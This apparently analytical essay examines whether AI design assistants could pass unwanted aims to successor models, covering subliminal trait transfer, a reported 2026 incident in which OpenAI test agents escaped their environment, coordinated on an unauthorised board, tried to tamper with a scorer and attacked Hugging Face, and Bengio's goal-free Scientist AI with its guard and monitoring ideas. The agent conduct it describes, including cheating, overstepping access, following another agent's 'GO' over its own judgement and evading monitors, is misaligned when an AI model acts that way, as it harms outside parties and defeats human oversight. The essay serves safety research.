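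Suppose the teacher and the student each have two weights, x and y, which start at 0. Each model's "number" output is x + y, and its "wolf" output is x. The teacher has developed a preference for wolves, which has raised its x to 1 and therefore its number output to 1 as well. The student trains only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, raises the student's x and y equally, because both contribute equally to that output. It stops at x = y = 0.5, where the number outputs match. The student's wolf output has also risen from 0 to 0.5.

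Now suppose the student has a different base, in which the wolf output is x − y. The same training again ends at x = y = 0.5, but the wolf output stays at 0.

Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output on the training data responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the data are about, unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for that data.

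*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this argument covers only one step close to the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after that step in a small network. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare, meaningless outputs. The student learned only to copy those three outputs, on images of random noise, yet it recognised about 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, only a very small component of each student step pointed in the teacher's direction, but the effect added up over training. When the researchers removed that component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before.

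*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language models. Telling a model to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. A student that imitates the teacher's number sequences learns to add a similar vector. A different base model represents animals differently, so the same vector doesn't represent that preference there. This account also predicts which traits won't transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the model's stated preferences, and students didn't pick up those preferences from number sequences either.

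### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably transmits traits. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts all one million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table, 16,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the original table. The wolf preference passed most strongly at rank 32, faded at higher ranks, and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

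The preference also depends on the system prompt, a short text that tells a model who it is before a conversation starts. At rank 32, students mentioned wolves this often:

| System prompt during training | Asked with the Qwen prompt | Asked with no prompt | Asked with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

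A student model can name wolves 96% of the time under one prompt and less than 1% of the time under another. This makes the channel unreliable, but it also makes a successor harder to test, because a test under the wrong prompt would find nothing.

Calling the effect a LoRA artifact may also be too dismissive. Kitkana and Arora trained all of their student model's weights, and it still learned the digits, so the basic mechanism doesn't need LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably with GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

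*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes the transfer of traits more serious than a favourite animal. Unsafe traits passed from agent to agent through filtered records of their actions, including in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The records differed enough in style that a simple program could always tell the biased teacher's from the base model's. But the biased teacher's recorded actions were more cautious, so a student that merely copied them should have become safer.

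In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model picks up its teacher's misalignment even when the student writes all its own training answers and the teacher only provides the probability that it would have written each word. The teacher's role resembles that of a design assistant that grades a successor's work without writing any of it.

Some traits pass from teacher to student more readily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers that had trained on a science test improved every student's score on it, even when the students were trained on number sequences. A hidden trigger for refusing requests passed only weakly through such sequences. A student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a test for the original trait can miss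 this.

It isn't clear that the animal experiments transmit aims, because a student could keep mentioning wolves without doing anything for their sake. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) observes that every teacher in these experiments *likes* the animal, so the experiments can't show whether the student acquires the liking or only has the animal in mind.

This route should mostly not apply to a successor that developers train from scratch, because it starts with new weights. The route is more of a concern when a company builds successive versions from the same base model and lets each one write or grade training data for the next.

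### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They didn't need an aim of their own to start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on a task rarely gave up, and they found each other through an unauthorised message board that other agents had improvised. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

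OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had requested.

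About 1,200 agents used the board in that week to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, says in a summary of the METR report that the most common reason in the agents' reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for the solution to a particular task, or for access the group could share. Many agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

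Most of the agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating. They had read about the public version of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Their task goal and this mistaken belief were enough to lead them to attack another company. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Some agents drifted away from their task goals. They stopped working on their own problem and collected whatever access might be useful to the others, and a few gave up their own attempt to find out something for the group. They also adopted each other's goals. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO" with a deadline. Each agent's goal may have lapsed at the end of its run, but its notes on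 the board gave the next agent a reason to continue the project. So an aim can persist across tasks in shared records as well as in a model's weights.

Several agents read the board, called the project unethical and left. One group's activity kept blocking another's, and some agents took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data.

The habit had probably started in training. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and both this use and complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the cheating. Rogero says, more harshly, that OpenAI kept training its models while they were successfully hacking its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several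 signs before the breach.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, quarantined the main model's weights, and delayed its largest training runs. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold while the company studied smaller ones. OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the models' reasoning during all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

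### Is a design assistant with a standing aim worse than other agents?

A standing aim is arguably more dangerous in a design assistant than in other AI systems. If a company finds a harmful standing aim in a customer-service agent, it can withdraw the agent and prevent further damage. Withdrawing a design assistant may come too late, because if it has favoured its aim in the systems it helped to build, those systems can go on pursuing that aim and may be building successors of their own.

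A mere trait can fade as one model trains the next. Suppose a taste for wolves loses 40% of its strength each time (an invented figure). After five generations about 8% remains, because a taste for wolves doesn't lead a model to restore what was lost. By contrast, an assistant that wanted later models to share its aim could notice the loss and make up for it. A trait can also persist without that effort if the evaluator keeps rewarding it, as OpenAI's did with goblins.

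The argument applies to a real assistant only if the assistant has an aim beyond its current task, and there is little evidence that any present model has one. Hacker-Opus showed no sign of such an aim despite training that encouraged misbehaviour. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It found that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. The agents at OpenAI came closer to having such an aim, but they disagreed with each other and changed their minds when they were told to in a message. An assistant that inconsistent would have trouble carrying out a plan across several generations of models.

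The assistant would also have to know how to give the successor its aim, and Jose and Stastny's main experiment suggests this is hard. They wrote some 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, and trained a model on them before it learned to cheat. The model praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. An assistant trying to shape a successor's aims could fail in the same way. It might do better with aims that don't conflict with what the successor has already learned, since training on other documents, which tied reward hacking to particular ethical views, did produce cheating models with those views. If the two systems shared a base model, the assistant might also pass on some of its traits unintentionally, by writing training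 data.

People still test the successor. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of catching an implanted aim. If every generation faced an independent test, the aim would get through three in a row with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the tests all missed the same aims, an aim that got past the first would get past the others too, and the probability would stay at 20%. Real tests are probably somewhere in between, and developers may have less time for them as the work speeds up.

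Recent experience with testing and monitoring is mixed. Hacker-Opus looked normal in ordinary alignment tests but joined every simulated attack. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the four incidents, and some of its new monitors would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation. But OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A version of that monitoring existed at the time, but OpenAI wasn't running it on those tests.

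These cases show models acquiring unwanted habits from training, and traits passing between models that share a base, but none shows an assistant deliberately giving a successor its own aim. So the argument holds as a conditional: if a design assistant had an aim that reached past its tasks, the damage would be harder to undo than with most other agents. Such an assistant wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous overall. An agent running a power grid could do far more harm in an afternoon, and nobody could test its actions first, whereas a design assistant's work normally goes through months of training and testing before public release.

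The 2025 model's weakened detection tool suggests that a company should be most careful when the assistant also writes the tests for its successor, because a single unwanted aim can then affect both the successor and the tests meant to detect it. Even without knowing what aims the assistant has, the company could have people write those tests, or use a model with a different base, which would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

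## A research system designed to have no goals: Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train an AI system that never acquires goals of its own, whereas tests and monitors look for unwanted goals after training has produced them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called a *Scientist AI*. It would explain the world and estimate how likely things are, with no preference about what happens. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the idea that people must accept AI agents to get the benefits of AI.

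Bengio and his colleagues blame unwanted goals on two standard training methods. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on an evaluator, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive. The full Scientist AI would avoid both methods and calculate only probabilities, whereas the advice-only AI of 2012 would still calculate the best action for achieving a goal.

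### A model of the world and a machine for answering questions

The design has two parts. The *world model* generates theories that could explain the available data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, about what causes what. Its weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so shorter theories have higher priors.

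The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. The theories don't give this probability directly. A theory may include the probability that rain makes the grass wet, but the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, also depends on sprinklers and everything else that wets grass. Adding up all the possibilities would take far too long, so the network learns to approximate the total.

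The game of Go shows why it might help to separate the world model from the inference machine. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo could practise on as many games as it could generate from those rules. A world model could likewise generate practice questions for the inference machine, which might then need much less real data than a language model does. But programmers gave AlphaGo the rules, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules itself.

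Because people lie and make mistakes, a process called *contextualisation* would turn most text into records of who said what before the system is trained on it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the example of a Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The claim is false, but the record that the society made it is true. The system has to explain why the society made the claim, and the truth of the claim is only one possible explanation. People can later ask the system how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what somebody would say about it.

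In the 2026 version, a network called the Predictor supplies the probabilities. An Explainer suggests intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess, much as a proof sketch makes a conjecture easier to judge.

### Removing the ingredients of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree:

| Ingredient | Meaning | What the design does |
|---|---|---|
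| Intelligence | Acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it | Keeps it |
| Affordances | The range of things a system can do in the world | Limits the output to the best estimate of a probability |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some outcomes and acting on the preference | Trains on an objective that favours no outcome, and keeps no memory between questions |

Bengio and his coauthors argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. They restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails. Limiting affordances protects less than it appears to, because people act on the system's answers, so most of the safety has to come from the absence of goals.

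Bengio and his colleagues say a system has a preference if it favours one outcome over another that is otherwise equivalent. A program that learns to sort pictures by estimating accurate probabilities has no preference, but it would have one if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

The 2026 paper requires the Predictor's training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means developers may not reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor can forecast those effects, but they don't feed back into its training. Formally, if two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should make no difference to how training proceeds.

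In a simplified version of an example in the paper, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Publishing any forecast from 25% to 75% for the chance of "up" makes that the actual chance, so a forecaster can steer the counter and still be accurate. To steer it to +10, the forecaster would forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 10, including at −5 and at +5. But because up and down are mirror images here, a consequence-invariant forecaster that gives 75% at +5 has to give 25% at −5, so it can't steer the counter to +10.

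The Predictor could still steer the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Real situations may also have fewer useful symmetries than this one. A half-trained network will make errors that favour one side, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be invariant, but not every Predictor it produces.

### Why more computation should make it safer

For a given prior and set of data, each consistent question has one correct probability. The network meets its training objective best by giving exactly that probability, so more computing power should bring its answers closer to it. The practice questions are synthetic, so the network needn't run out of them. With a system trained to maximise reward, extra computing power may instead let it find ways to cheat that a weaker system would miss. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their design to become safer as it becomes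 more capable.

"Correct" here means correct given the data. If the data contain very little about some hazard, more computation will only show more exactly how uncertain the system should be. Questions with an impossible premise have no correct probability, and any answer would satisfy the objective, so the system has to reject them. The argument also describes what happens as computing power grows without limit, and it doesn't show how close a particular network is to the correct probabilities.

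### Two theories about one successor

Averaging over theories matters most when the most likely theory is also the reassuring one. Suppose a company wants to know whether a proposed successor is safe to release, and the world model has two theories (all numbers are invented). Theory A is that the successor is safe, with a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Theory B is that it behaves well only when it recognises a test, with a 60% chance of causing serious harm. B takes two more bits to write down, so its prior weight is a quarter of A's, which gives A 80% and B 20%. Both theories predict the successor's good results on ordinary tests, so those results don't change the weights.

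The average chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.128, or about 13%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1%. If the company accepts no more than 5%, it would block the release based on the average but allow it based on the likelier theory alone.

The developers then disguise a test as ordinary work. Theory A gives the successor a 95% chance of passing and theory B gives it 40%. Multiplying each theory's weight by the probability it gave to the result, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 100%, gives:

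| Result | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguised test yet | 80% | 20% | 13% |
| Passes one | 90% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Passes two | 96% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Fails the first | 25% | 75% | 45% |

The average covers only the theories the world model has found. Without theory B, the system would have reported 1% and had no reason for another test. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They would have the system consider all the theories human scientists have already proposed, which would include B but not a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

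### Choosing experiments

One intended use is scientific research. Bengio and colleagues want the system to suggest experiments like the disguised test, because the theories disagree about the result. On a scale where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, the question of which theory is right starts with 0.72 bits. One disguised test removes 0.21 bits on average, while another ordinary test would remove none.

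There are too many possible experiments to list, so developers would train a generator to suggest them. The system would invent an experiment, pick a theory from the world model and simulate the result as if that theory were true. After many simulations, a second network could estimate how informative an experiment would be, and the generator would learn to suggest informative ones more often. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

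Gwern argued that agents gain an advantage by choosing their own experiments. But a system that chooses experiments seems to have a goal, and it might even find that tampering with its sources of information scores well. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such plans and have the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations can't affect. They would also screen the experiments it suggests for danger.

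That seems reasonable for a single experiment, which needs only a task goal, but a long series is harder to keep free of goals. The 2026 rules allow results to be added to the data for a later training run, so each version influences what the next one is trained on. If a company then kept whichever version had suggested the most profitable experiments, it would be selecting versions by the consequences of their suggestions, which the rules forbid.

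### Checking what agents do

The system could also serve as a guard for AI agents. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the Scientist AI's forecast with independent checks. The guard estimates the chance that an action violates the safety rules under at least one plausible reading, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. An agent would then gain less by finding a convenient reading. The 2026 paper applies a similar check to the Predictor's own answers, comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

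Small risks can add up even when every answer passes the guard. Suppose the guard allows any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by less than 6%, and a project uses 50 answers that each raise them by 5%. Together they multiply the odds by 1.05^50, or more than 11. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could set a risk budget for a whole deployment, but they leave the details to future work.

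*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any guard program that always labels agents safe or unsafe will mislabel some agent. The proof constructs an agent that looks up the label it will get and does the opposite. If the guard labels that agent unsafe, the agent does no harm, and the guard's mistake is to block something harmless. A cautious guard could therefore still prevent harm, though it would block some useful work.

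### Designing a more advanced AI

The Scientist AI's intended use closest to a design assistant's job is helping people build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Bengio and colleagues want it to help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can be built with assured safety, or whether something fundamental prevents this, especially as computing power grows. If it is possible, researchers would need to know how, and whether the assurance could be certain or only probable. They would look for experiments that could decide between rival hypotheses and, if uncertainty remained, for a path that gave them strong assurance before each step.

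The argument for using a Scientist AI to help design a successor is that researchers could trust its advice more than an agent's. An agent with goals of its own might give advice that serves them, such as proposing code for the successor with a back door that people can't detect. A system with no preference about which successor people build has no reason to do this. Researchers could treat its probabilities as honest estimates and concentrate on whether they are accurate. They would still need to try hard to break every proposed design, since a method that works now may fail with more intelligent systems.

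Bengio and colleagues also argue that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent for defence. Hostile people could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or somebody could use an uncontrolled agent as a geopolitical threat. Regulations and treaties would reduce these risks but couldn't eliminate them.

In this arrangement, people set the objective, the system proposes theories and designs, and people use its probabilities to help judge them. The system keeps its weights and data but no memory of earlier questions. A successor built from one of these designs inherits any errors in the estimates behind the design.

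Honest probabilities would reduce one of those errors. The earlier adviser that ranked a million designs overrated the winner by a factor of two. It could have corrected this by halving every score, but only if the usual size of its errors was known. The Scientist AI's network also makes errors of unknown size in approximating the correct probabilities, so a search for the design with the lowest estimated risk would still favour designs whose risk the network had underestimated.

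### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program, or *wrapper*, could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The program queries the Scientist AI about what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The Scientist AI still has no memory, but each query contains the results of the earlier steps. The combined system then pursues the goal, as a loop of Drexler's bounded services does.

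Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility themselves and propose guarding against it with security measures, laws, and another copy of the Scientist AI that refuses dangerous questions. A thief who ran the stolen weights without that second copy would avoid the technical part of this defence. Byrnes had hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would take substantial technical work, but this loop takes little.

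The objection doesn't show that the predictor has aims of its own. Someone has to write the goal into the wrapper, where others can read it, whereas nobody could find Hacker-Opus's pursuit of high scores by reading a program. So the proposal still answers the question of whether a design assistant needs goals. It protects much less well against people who want to build a dangerous agent, and the formal argument in the 2026 paper doesn't cover wrapped systems.

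### Whether training could still produce a hidden aim

Even a network trained only to predict could in principle develop an aim of its own through learned optimisation. The 2025 paper gives two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory that contains a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and ten extra bits reduce its prior by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. These arguments are stronger against an elaborate plan than against a slight bias, which might add few bits and reduce accuracy only slightly. The length penalty applies to the theories, but an aim could form in the weights of the network that assesses them.

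The 2026 paper instead gives a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both invented numbers), the chance would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the bound would be 1 and would not rule anything out.

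Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

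The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. A Predictor that generally underrated emotional harm could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone, and a hidden aim would also link errors. The case for a small C is better, since consequence-invariant training has no signal that directly favours dangerous Predictors, but it is also informal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, calls the danger "extremely small" under the stated conditions. Nobody can yet calculate C or R. Researchers could disprove a small R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but a failed search wouldn't prove that R is small.

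The Explainer might expose some hidden aims, because its statements must improve the predictions and people can read them. Bengio and colleagues admit that a belief the network never puts into words could escape this check. Their argument also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or misuse.

### What exists so far

As of November 2026, LawZero's list of research included no trained Scientist AI of any size. The only experiment on the list tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not a Scientist AI. The researchers masked part of a model's internal activity at a chosen sentence, or added random noise there, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking during training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell that it is being trained.

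Some components work on a small scale. Researchers have trained networks to generate causal theories in proportion to their correct weights, but only for short theories in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than frontier models. Contextualisation has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

The Scientist AI is a long way behind the agents it is supposed to check. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio said LawZero planned to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. He also said the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to keep funding a second frontier system while companies such as Anthropic speed up their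 AI development.

In January 2026 Bengio was increasingly confident that the approach could work within a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He acknowledged that most leading companies still preferred agents because they were under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. He has since urged companies, governments and researchers to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Stopping would give LawZero more time to catch up.

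In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models as guards. These could be ready much sooner than the full Scientist AI, but they would start from models that learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning a language model with the Scientist AI's objective and contextualised data. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an ordinary one would give the first direct evidence of whether the method makes answers more accurate and safer.
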